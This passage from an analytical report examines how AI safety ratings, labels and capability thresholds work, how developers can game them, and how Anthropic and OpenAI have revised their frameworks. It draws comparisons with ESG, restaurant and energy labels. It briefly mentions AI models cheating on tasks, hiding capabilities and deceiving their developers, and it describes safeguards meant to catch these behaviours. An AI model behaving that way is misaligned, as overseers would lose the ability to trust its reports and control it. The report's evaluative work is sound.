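| Accuracy counts for half, the others for a quarter each | 60 | 70 |
| Accuracy counts for a fifth, the others for two-fifths each | 78 | 70 |
| Lowest score | 30 | 70 |

The first system is better than the second, equal to it or far worse, depending on the method. Choosing any of the four methods requires a value judgment. Even taking a plain average means judging that 20 extra points for privacy make up for 20 missing points for accuracy.

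The letter grades in the AI Safety Index have the same problem. For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence from public documents and a company questionnaire, and sorted it into six areas. Outside reviewers graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades, weighting each area equally. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got higher than a D in "existential safety", which covers preparations for keeping control of AI that could outperform people.

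On the usual American scale, a D is worth 1 point and a C+ is worth 2.3. A company with a D in one area can still average a C+ if its other five grades average about 2.6, between a C+ and a B−. The institute publishes the separate grades, but a reader who sees only "C+" in a headline will miss the D. Many people who consult an AI safety index probably care most about existential safety.

The index also grades companies, not products. If a company sells one model that almost never cheats on its tasks and another that often does, a buyer would learn very little about either from the company's grade. The buyer would learn more from a test of each model, such as one that measures the share of runs in which it cheats across 25 scenarios.

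A cheating rate is narrower than a safety grade and much easier to interpret, but it is still an average. If the tester ran all 25 scenarios equally often, a model could reach 8% by cheating in 8% of the runs of each scenario, or by cheating every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. A buyer whose work resembles one of those two scenarios would want to know which of these had happened. Readers also have to notice that a higher cheating rate is worse, whereas on most scorecards a higher number is better.

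### Why raters disagree about the same company

Investors have long used similar overall grades. ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, such as pollution, working conditions and board independence. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings of six large agencies. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' scores moved perfectly together, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Agencies that rate companies' ability to repay debt agree far more closely.

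Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon traced the disagreement between rating agencies to three sources. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of it. For example, one agency might judge working conditions by how many employees leave, and another by how many take the company to court. Differences in scope accounted for 38%, as when one agency counts political lobbying and another ignores it. Differences in the weight agencies gave each topic accounted for only 6%.

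They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it well on individual topics too. Separate grades are therefore less independent than they look when the same people assign all of them. An AI rating organization could reduce this problem by having different people assess each property, or by hiding the company's name from assessors where the evidence allows it.

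Much of this probably applies to AI. The AI Safety Index relies on documents and company answers, while another rater might test how models behave. A company with excellent policies and a model that often cheats would do well on the Index and badly on the tests, without either rater having made a mistake. The exact percentages are less likely to apply, because they depend on those six agencies and the topics they covered.

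The ESG results suggest that designers should settle what to measure, and how, before they debate how much weight to give each measure. Designers tend to argue about weights, partly because weights are easy to see and change. If two AI raters both publish a grade for "safety", a buyer can learn more from what each one tested than from the difference between their grades.

### The case for a single grade

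The best argument for a single grade is that many people won't read anything else. Someone choosing a voice assistant in a shop may give the label a few seconds. With six grades, that person might pick one at random, count the good ones or give up. Many buyers would average the grades themselves, probably less carefully than a panel of experts would.

Sellers would also quote separate grades selectively. A company with an A for privacy and an E for accuracy would advertise the A. An overall grade makes this harder, because the company can't choose which part of its performance to advertise. It also lets journalists compare many products quickly and gives managers at a low-scoring company a clear reason to be embarrassed.

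People who work with AI see some of these advantages. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed practitioners about labels partly inspired by energy labels. The interviewees looked at prototypes, according to the Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels*, and thought labels would mainly help developers communicate with other people and help those without technical expertise make decisions. They liked how quickly they could learn something from a label, but recognized that a simple label leaves out detail. They disagreed about whether companies could certify themselves or needed a third party.

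Fischer and colleagues report that the labels also nudged the interviewees' own priorities toward sustainability. These labels can show how efficiently a model uses resources as well as how well it performs. If practitioners care more about a property because they see it on a label, ordinary buyers probably will too. Leaving a property off may then make people care less about it, which is a reason to choose the properties before the design.

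Pfeuffer's two experiments offer limited support for overall grades. The traffic light changed people's trust both when it graded only data security and privacy and when it graded seven requirements together. But the experiments used different people and materials, and neither tested whether participants could say what the light covered, so people may respond to an overall grade without understanding it.

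A single grade makes most sense for cheap products that people choose quickly and can easily replace. A hospital buying Lantern has months to decide and a great deal to lose, so it can manage a page of separate results. A label for both kinds of buyer could keep the overall grade but limit it to a set number of points above the lowest score on any essential property. If the limit were ten points, the system that scored 90, 90 and 30 would get 40 overall instead of 70. The label could also show the weakest property, for example "C overall, weakest on accuracy". Nobody appears to have tested this kind of label on buyers of AI.

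### What people conclude from a missing label

In both of Pfeuffer's experiments, participants rated products with no label about the same as products with the middle level. In the first experiment, everyone rated the unlabeled products first and may have chosen the middle of the scale because they had no better basis for a rating. In the second, Pfeuffer mixed unlabeled products with labeled ones, and the result was the same.

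Pfeuffer regards it as a bias to assume that an unknown product is average, and argues that the law should require labels with several levels. The assumption can be reasonable, but it becomes a mistake when companies can choose whether to show the label, because the ones with bad results will leave it off.

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out how fully rational buyers would judge a product without a label. Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, sellers know their own scores, and an honest label costs nothing. If buyers assume that an unlabeled product scores 50, every seller above 50 gains by using the label. The remaining unlabeled products then average 25. Once buyers realize this, sellers between 25 and 50 gain from the label too, and the process continues until only the worst products lack one. Buyers should therefore assume that any product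 without a label is of the lowest quality.

Real people often stop reasoning too early. In a game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player in each pair could reveal a number to the other or withhold it. These players tended to reveal good numbers and withhold bad ones, but many of their partners weren't suspicious enough of withheld numbers unless they got repeated feedback. Pfeuffer's participants, who rated unlabeled products as average, seem to have stopped at the first step too, although nobody had told them that sellers could choose whether to use a label.

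If real buyers behave this way, a voluntary label with three levels will become a pass-only seal, with only green lights appearing on products. A red light lowers trust compared with no label, so a company with a red product will leave the label off. A yellow light adds almost no trust, so few companies will pay for one. This outcome is a stronger argument for compulsory labels than the bias itself.

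However, an AI product can lack a label for reasons other than poor quality. Even an AAL-1 audit is expensive, so a small developer may not be able to afford one. Other products are too new for anyone to have assessed them, or fall outside the scheme.

People do become more suspicious when someone points out that a label is missing. In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, participants rated two AI systems. One group saw the detailed seal on one system and read that the other "has not received a certification label". The other group read that sentence about both systems. The first group rated the uncertified system lower for competence (3.92 compared with 4.21) and was less willing to use it (3.03 compared with 3.32).

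De Almeida and colleagues attribute this drop to earlier exposure to the seal. But they reversed the order of the systems for half of the participants, so some seem to have rated the uncertified system first. The drop is also small, at about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Still, the finding suggests that a successful seal could hurt competitors whose products are just as good but have not gone through certification.

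The two sets of results are compatible because the studies handled the missing label differently. Pfeuffer left the label off without comment, and people assumed the product was average. De Almeida and colleagues stated that the system was uncertified, and people who could compare it with a certified one rated it lower. In Sheldon and Jenkins's experiment, many readers of emissions reports were even more trusting than Pfeuffer's participants and assumed that someone had verified figures that nobody had checked.

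A designer can reduce the guesswork by giving each reason for a missing label its own public wording. "Not assessed", "assessed and did not pass" and "expired" mean different things, but all three look the same on a product page without a label. The organization that runs the label could list every product's status in a public register and require sellers to display it. Companies that fail would object, and the rule might discourage some from applying, but without it buyers will treat a failed product as an average one.

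The same wording helps when a product has a label for one property and nothing for the others. A label for Lantern could look like this:

| Property | Result | Who checked, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking emergency patients correctly | Not assessed | Nobody outside the company |
| Protecting patient records | Not assessed | Nobody outside the company |
| Refusing to help with known biological weapons | No failure found | Outside auditor, basic three-week check, March 2026 |

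The label can't give Lantern an overall grade because two of the three properties have no score, and counting them as 0 or as average would invent a result. A hospital manager can see from the label within seconds that the audit did not cover the two properties the hospital most needs to know about. Lantern's seller would much prefer a seal that read "independently audited", which would be true but would not show those gaps.

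## Setting cut-offs that developers will try to reach or avoid

A cut-off between two levels of a label can make one point of performance worth more to a developer than the next ten. Suppose a label scores Lantern's ranking of patients out of 100 and turns green at 70. A version that scores 69 is nearly the same product as one that scores 70, but hospitals see a yellow label on the first and a green label on the second. Lantern's seller therefore has a strong reason to raise the score from 69 to 70 and little reason to go on to 80.

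If the seller reaches the cut-off by making Lantern rank patients better, the cut-off has worked. Threshold gaming means trying to land on the favorable side of a cut-off without improving what the rating should measure. Outsiders have trouble telling gaming from real improvement because both produce a score of 70.

### Which side of the line pays

A developer gains by reaching the next level on an assurance or conformance scale. For example, a company with an AAL-2 audit could win customers from a rival with an AAL-1 audit. On a capability scale, the developer usually gains by staying below the threshold, because crossing it brings duties. Under Anthropic's policy before February 2026, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have required very costly protections or even a pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for changing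 the policy.

But some customers and investors want powerful models, so a developer may be happy to announce a top capability rating while trying to limit the duties attached to it.

A developer can game a cut-off in at least five ways. It can narrow the scope, for example by submitting its best-behaved product or leaving out the use most likely to fail. It can repeat a test and report only the result it likes, or choose a lenient assessor. If the threshold is loosely worded, it can wait for the results before choosing the interpretation that suits it.

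The other way is to test with little effort, which matters mostly on capability scales. A tester who gives a model little time, few tools or poor instructions will find less ability than a determined attacker would, but can still truthfully report that the model failed the tasks.

All of this can happen without anyone lying. An engineer who reruns a test after a disappointing score and stops after a good one may sincerely believe that something was wrong with the earlier runs.

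### How repeat tests turn a fail into a pass

Suppose Lantern's true score is 66 and the cut-off is 70. Measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds of test results fall within 5 points of the true score. Lantern passes only if the error raises its score by at least 4 points, or 0.8 standard deviations, which happens in 21% of tests.

If the seller runs four tests and reports the best, Lantern misses the green label only when all four fail, which has a probability of 0.79⁴, or 39%. Lantern therefore has a 61% chance of passing. With ten tests, the chance rises to 91%. The best of four results averages about 71, which looks like a narrow but genuine pass, even though Lantern's true score is 4 points below the cut-off.

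The reverse happens on a capability scale, where developers want to score below the threshold. If a model's true score is 74 and the threshold is 70, a single test has a 21% chance of putting it below the threshold, and the lowest of four tests has a 61% chance. This error is probably worse, because a dangerous model goes without the protections it needs.

The calculation assumes that errors in different tests are independent. If every test uses the same flawed questions, retesting helps the developer less. A retest is fair if the developer has fixed something since the previous test and the report mentions the earlier result.

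### Cars, nursing homes and website seals

American car makers face cut-offs of this kind. The Gas Guzzler Tax on inefficient cars rises in steps, so a maker pays $1,000 in tax on a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and nothing on one rated at 22.5. Fuel-economy labels also round to whole numbers, so 22.5 appears as 23. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that automakers precisely manipulated their ratings to just qualify for better treatment under both the tax and the labels.

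Bunching, a surplus of cars rated just above a cut-off, is a sign that companies aimed for it. If none had, about as many cars would land just below the cut-off as just above. Bunching alone can't show whether a company slightly improved the car or only its rating. The method also needs many ratings, and too few AI models have come near any one threshold for anyone to use it on them yet.

The US government rates nursing homes from one to five stars, partly on evidence the homes supply. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, studied 1,219 Californian homes from 2009 to 2013. Independent inspectors set each home's starting stars, then the home's own reports on staffing and quality of care could add or remove up to two. Over the five years, the share of homes with four or five stars overall rose from 35% to 55%, while the inspection stars hardly changed.

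That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the government awards inspection stars on a curve within each state, so their distribution would have stayed flat even if every home had improved. Han and colleagues' correlations are better evidence. Inspection stars and self-reported stars had a correlation of only about 0.2 in the same year, and good self-reports did not predict a better inspection the following year. Complaints to the state also tracked the inspection stars, not the extra stars that homes earned from their own reports.

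Homes had a financial incentive to earn more stars, since three-star homes made an average profit of $10.44 per patient per day and five-star homes made $16.88. In the data, 125 homes with three stars from inspectors reached five through their own reports, while only four fell from five to three. Still, of the homes they suspected of inflating their ratings, Han and colleagues classed only about 6% as likely inflators. Some of the rest may have really improved in areas that inspectors don't check.

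The government now takes staffing figures from payroll data, but the quality measures still come largely from the nursing homes themselves, as *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (2023) explains. The US health department's inspector general reported in *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) that homes had failed to report 43% of the falls that put Medicare-enrolled residents in hospital with a major injury. These falls count toward the public quality measures, so a home that reports them honestly can look worse than one that doesn't. Similarly, AI developers who test their own models for dangerous abilities can look worse if they report the results honestly.

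Companies can also distort a rating by choosing whether to apply for it. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared popular websites that displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with those that didn't, about half a million sites in all. It used data from the firm SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to check for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

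A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so seeing the seal should have made a shopper slightly more suspicious. This was probably because the seal was easy to get and dubious sites had the most to gain from reassuring visitors. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years.

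TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every site had to change something before getting the seal. The findings and TRUSTe's reply could both be true, since a bad site can improve enough to earn a seal and still be worse than average. A more serious objection is that TRUSTe's rules did not cover spyware or the amount of email a site sent, so some sites failed tests that TRUSTe had never set. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that users still take a seal as a general sign of good conduct.

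A stricter seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287. The sample is too small to be sure of the difference, but the result fits the idea that careful checking deters untrustworthy applicants. In AI audits, the developers with the most doubtful reputations could similarly rush to buy the cheapest assurance level.

### Restaurant grades and the case that levels improve conduct

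The best-known opposing evidence comes from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving restaurants a card after each hygiene inspection, with an A for scores of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card.

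Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and reported three effects:

- Where display was compulsory, inspection scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules.
- Customers responded to the grades. Revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by about 1% at C restaurants. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had made no difference to its revenue.
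- Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

The fall in illness mattered most to the argument because scores could have risen without kitchens getting cleaner. An average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so the difference between a B and an A was worth around $13,000. An inspector who knew that might find it hard to give an 89, just short of an A. Jin and Leslie recognized this problem and used the hospital data to show that kitchens had really become cleaner.

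That part of the evidence has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illness. They found that a major salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Illness was already falling across the region when grading started. In 1998 reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

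Ho and colleagues also ran the original statistical model on the other Southern Californian counties as if those counties had introduced compulsory grades in 1998, though none had changed its grading. In their version of the analysis, the estimated effect of compulsory grades was a fall in hospital admissions of about 27% in Los Angeles and 24% in the other counties.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original conclusion. They found that admissions fell markedly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That could explain part of the pattern, but the eggs are a simpler explanation, because the effect would have to be about as strong in counties without the new rules as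 in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, which still stand. Those results show that grades changed where people ate and what inspectors recorded, and probably how clean the kitchens were, but there is no longer good evidence that fewer people fell ill. Officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the debates Ho and colleagues found over whether to adopt restaurant grades.

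Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the grades to be reliable. A restaurant near a cut-off could get a different grade depending on which inspector visited.

### Levels as a spur to AI safeguards

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is the clearest AI example of a level that led a developer to work on its safeguards. Anthropic had hoped that its Responsible Scaling Policy would make staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first two and a half years and judged that this had worked, because the need to meet ASL-3 drove it to build increasingly accurate classifiers for content about chemical and biological weapons. It put the ASL-3 protections into effect for relevant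 models in May 2025.

This is the company's own account, and we can't know what it would have done without the policy. Anthropic also had other reasons to prevent misuse, such as its reputation and the prospect of regulation. Still, the level plausibly prompted the work, since the policy named a standard in advance and the company then built what the standard required. Other companies followed, and Williams and Freund count 11 that have adopted similar frameworks. As with the restaurants, the evidence is about effort, and the harm is too rare to tell whether the effort reduced it.

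The thresholds worked less well as measurements. Anthropic had expected that crossing one would be a clear event it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found the capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models clearly came close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not establish whether they had crossed it.

Anthropic had the most trouble with biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high either, because a model that knows the right answers may still not be able to help someone succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

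In terms of the earlier example, the score has a wide margin of error and a better test arrives too late. A company in that position could interpret the uncertainty in its own favor. Anthropic reports that it instead applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Both cases are evidence that developers will not always game a capability threshold.

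They are weaker evidence about thresholds that trigger more demanding requirements. Anthropic could meet ASL-3 alone and at a reasonable cost. The highest security level on a scale from the research organization RAND is meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model. Anthropic quotes RAND as saying that this level is "currently not possible". A developer that would have to stop work if its model crossed a threshold has far more reason to find that the model falls just short. Anthropic dropped its most demanding commitments before it reached the levels that would have triggered them.

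### When outsiders dispute the level

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. The group argued that this rating required extra safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not.

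Both sides accepted the High rating. They disagreed about whether the duties also depended on a second ability and, if so, whether the model had it. OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and judged the model against it, so nobody outside could tell whether it was sincerely clarifying the rule or reading it in a way that suited the company. OpenAI could have avoided much of the argument by publishing the condition, and the test for it, before it had a model that the rule might affect.

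Outsiders often lack the evidence to start such a dispute. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its reports. Its policy requires an independent review of a risk report only if the model passes a very high capability threshold and the company considers the report significantly redacted. So a lack of public disputes about a developer's levels is weak evidence that the levels are right.

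### Making a cut-off harder to game

One remedy is to add a margin by setting the pass mark above the level the designer wants. Another is to count the average of several tests instead of the best. The table gives the chance of a green label for two products, with the same measurement error as before. The designer wants products with a true score of 70 or more to pass, so the first should fail and the second should pass.

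| Rule | True score 66 | True score 74 |
|---|---|---|
| One test, pass mark 70 | 21% | 79% |
| Best of four, pass mark 70 | 61% | Almost 100% |
| One test, pass mark 75 | 4% | 42% |
| Best of four, pass mark 75 | 14% | 89% |
| Average of four, pass mark 70 | 5% | 95% |

The margin keeps out most weak products, but with a single test it also fails more than half of the good ones. Averaging keeps out almost as many weak products and passes nearly all the good ones, because it reduces the error without moving the cut-off. It works only if every result enters the average, so the developer has to register each test before running it. A margin is more useful on a capability scale, where treating a safe model as dangerous usually does less harm than treating a dangerous one as safe. Developers who apply safeguards because they can't rule out a capability are already using an informal margin.

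Neither method stops a developer from working toward the test itself. If everyone knows the pass mark is 75, sellers will aim at 75.

Publishing the score behind a rating reduces the reward for reaching the cut-off. A buyer who sees only "green" can't tell a score of 71 from one of 95. Listing every result, such as 61, 64, 68 and 71, would also show that the product passed only once in four attempts. Los Angeles published scores only for its worst restaurants, whose cards showed the actual score when it was below 70. The score has to appear on the label, because few buyers will look it up. A developer testing for dangerous abilities may have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it can usually still publish how many tasks it set and how many the model completed.

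Cut-offs are harder to game when the developer can't choose the tests. Los Angeles inspectors arrived at random times, and the switch to payroll data made it harder for nursing homes to exaggerate their staffing. An AI assessor could likewise pick the model version, the tasks and the number of attempts. Weak testing effort is harder to prevent, because the assessor may depend on the developer for time, tools and advice on getting the best out of the model, so the assessor should state how much effort went into the tests.

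Rules can also allow honest retests. From late 1998, a Los Angeles restaurant with a poor grade could fix the problem and pay $161 for another inspection, at most once a year. The limit matters because the chance of a lucky pass grows quickly with each attempt.

The last remedy is to change who pays the assessor. Website owners paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year, and Edelman notes that a certifier earns a fee for approving a site but nothing for turning it away. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. Edelman suggests making certifiers legally liable for careless approvals and requiring them to publish the complaints they receive.

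Experimental evidence suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

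AI auditing could copy the arrangement if developers paid into a common fund and an independent body assigned the auditors. It would be harder to run than in Gujarat, because few organizations can yet examine a leading AI model and some of them rely on the developers' goodwill for access. It would probably also have to be compulsory. BBBOnLine, the stricter of the two privacy seals, issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants, apparently because few sites chose to join.

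## Revising a scale while people rely on it

A rating can also change because the owner of the scale redefines a level. AI rating scales are new, and their owners often have good reasons to revise them. But most readers learn what a level means once and never check again, so a revision can make a correct belief false without their noticing. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are the best-documented example, because the company publishes its changes and the reasons for them.

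### What "ASL" has meant

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a list of nine versions of the policy, starting in September 2023. In the first version, an AI Safety Level (ASL) described both a model and its safeguards, so an "ASL-3 model" was one dangerous enough to need ASL-3 protections. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and deliberately left most of ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

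In October 2024, Anthropic narrowed the term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) to refer only to safeguards and introduced capability thresholds as a separate idea, so that it could match protections to particular abilities instead of broad classes of model. A reader who remembered the 2023 meaning would take "ASL-3" as a finding that a model is dangerous. But when Claude Opus 4 became the first model with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Anthropic had applied them as a precaution, without establishing that the model had crossed the capability threshold.

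The same revision changed the contents of some levels. ASL-2 security no longer had to guard against distillation, which is training a copycat model on another model's answers. Early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically, as they had before, but led to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought such abilities, at the level it had first considered, needed ASL-3 protections.

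In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level in advance. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anyone who remembered the old promise would have expected a definition of ASL-4 by the time Opus 4 came out, and one critic accused the company of breaking its word. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds and that Opus 4 was not ASL-4.

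The two meant different things by "ASL-4". The policy did specify which abilities would require more than ASL-3. But "ASL-4" now officially meant a set of safeguards, which Anthropic never clearly defined, according to Williams and Freund. Even the employee called a model "not ASL-4" seven months after the policy had stopped applying the term to models.

The next change, on May 14, 2025, narrowed the range of insider theft that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It argued that the main biological danger comes from many people using a model without working safeguards, and that this is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through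 theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model.

That argument is reasonable, but the timing was bad because Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic described the change as "a minor revision, amending a footnote". A reader who remembered the earlier standard would wrongly believe that ASL-3 still covers a skilled employee who decides to steal a model.

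Since February 2026, Anthropic has used "ASL" only for safeguards it already has in place. A reader who expects a more dangerous model to bring ASL-4 could therefore see "ASL-3" year after year and conclude that the models have not become more dangerous. The list of later changes includes no new definition of the term. Version 3.4, from July, still appeared to be current in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026), a newsletter article partly credited to a bot, examined the policy.

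### Safety arguments in place of future levels

For future models, Anthropic replaced preset lists of safeguards with a description of what a developer should be able to argue. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, the developer should be able to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If it could help create new weapons, the argument has to cover well-funded teams too. The policy suggests measures that would probably be necessary, but the developer can choose others.

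Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an example of such an argument. It makes eight numbered claims about the risk that Anthropic's models act against human interests in high-stakes settings. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and a later one is that any catastrophic harm would probably be stopped. Some claims have sub-claims, and a list of limitations follows.

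Anthropic gives two main reasons for the switch. It found that a list of controls for abilities nobody has yet seen is "overly rigid". It also feared that the higher levels would need safeguards no company could achieve alone. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

The main objection is that outsiders have less to hold the company to. They can compare a list of promised controls with what the company built, but they need expertise, and often confidential evidence, to judge an argument. Anthropic recognizes part of the problem, writing that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, but for now it largely judges its own.

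Williams and Freund identify a less visible change in the safeguards Anthropic starts with. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, it starts with more modest safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Both policies depend in principle on competitors, but a reader who remembers the old one will expect more protection by default than the new one provides.

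Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened by calling the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections. Readers could reasonably have taken that as more than a description of current plans.

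Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favorably. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain promises it won't keep, and they value the new reports. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency.

The arguments are probably better than the old levels for specialists, who can challenge a particular claim, and worse for everyone else. A journalist can't fit eight claims in a headline. Some of the claims also use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", and the experiments on climate reports suggest that readers will interpret such phrases in very different ways.

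### A threshold that changed as models approached it

Anthropic also revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the old policy, a model reached "AI R&D-4" if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept one closer to the old AI R&D-5, for AI that would compress two years of progress into one.

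Readers weren't sure whether this meant doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace. The policy now gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two years of such progress in one year would be a gain of 81 times (9 × 9), not 18.

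In July Anthropic narrowed the threshold again. Progress could be much faster than it would be without AI and still not cross the threshold, as long as the overall pace was constant or slowing. Anthropic wants to detect AI progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating.

On November 10 the company told investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner and Beacon Bot, it based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. In its newest model's safety document, dated November 9, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Someone who remembered AI R&D-4 would wrongly take the announcement to mean that a particular model had been tested and found able to do a junior researcher's job, and would expect the formal case for safety that the old policy required at that point.

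A skeptic could say that Anthropic removed a threshold just as it became hard to deny that its models had crossed it, and the timing supports that suspicion. But the company later declared the replacement threshold met based on forecasts, when it could have waited for clearer evidence. The wording mattered a great deal because the numbers were so close. METR reviewed the August report and calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate, against a threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

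### The European energy label

Adding levels to a scale instead of redefining the existing ones keeps old ratings correct but can make the scale harder to understand, as happened with the European Union's energy label. In the 1990s the label graded appliances from A to G. As fridges improved, more of them reached A, so the EU added A+ and A++ and later A+++. From July 2012 efficiency rules kept most fridges below A+ off the market, so an A+ could impress shoppers even though it was often the worst class on sale.

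Experiments suggest that the plus signs also weakened the label's effect. Stefanie Heinzle and Rolf Wüstenhagen (2012) asked German consumers to choose between televisions with different prices, features and energy classes. Energy efficiency influenced their choices less, and price more, when the scale included plus signs than when it ran from A to G. Folke Ölander and John Thøgersen (2014) also found that the extended scale influenced consumers less. This is probably because A+ and A+++ both look like top marks, while A and C clearly differ. The choices were hypothetical, so the effect in shops may differ.

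In March 2021 the EU returned to an A to G scale for fridges, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions. It set the new classes so that the top one would be empty or nearly empty at first, leaving room for improvement. A fridge could drop from A+++ to C without using any more electricity. The EU also changed how it calculated efficiency for some appliances, so there was no exact conversion from old classes to new ones and manufacturers had to grade their products again.

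Several features of the reset reduced confusion. The new label looked different and had a code that shoppers could scan for details. Shops had to replace the old labels within about two and a half weeks, so both scales were in use only briefly. Under the law, the next reset should be considered when 30% of the products sold reach class A, or 50% reach A or B. Because the EU set these thresholds in advance, a manufacturer can't easily claim that the EU changed the scale to hurt a particular product.

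AI capability scales could become crowded at the top in the same way. OpenAI has rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, its highest level, so a much more capable successor would get the same rating. Adding a "Critical+" level would leave the old ratings correct, but if people read warnings the way they read energy classes, they would underrate the extra step. That is a guess, because a high energy class is a form of praise and "Critical" is a warning.

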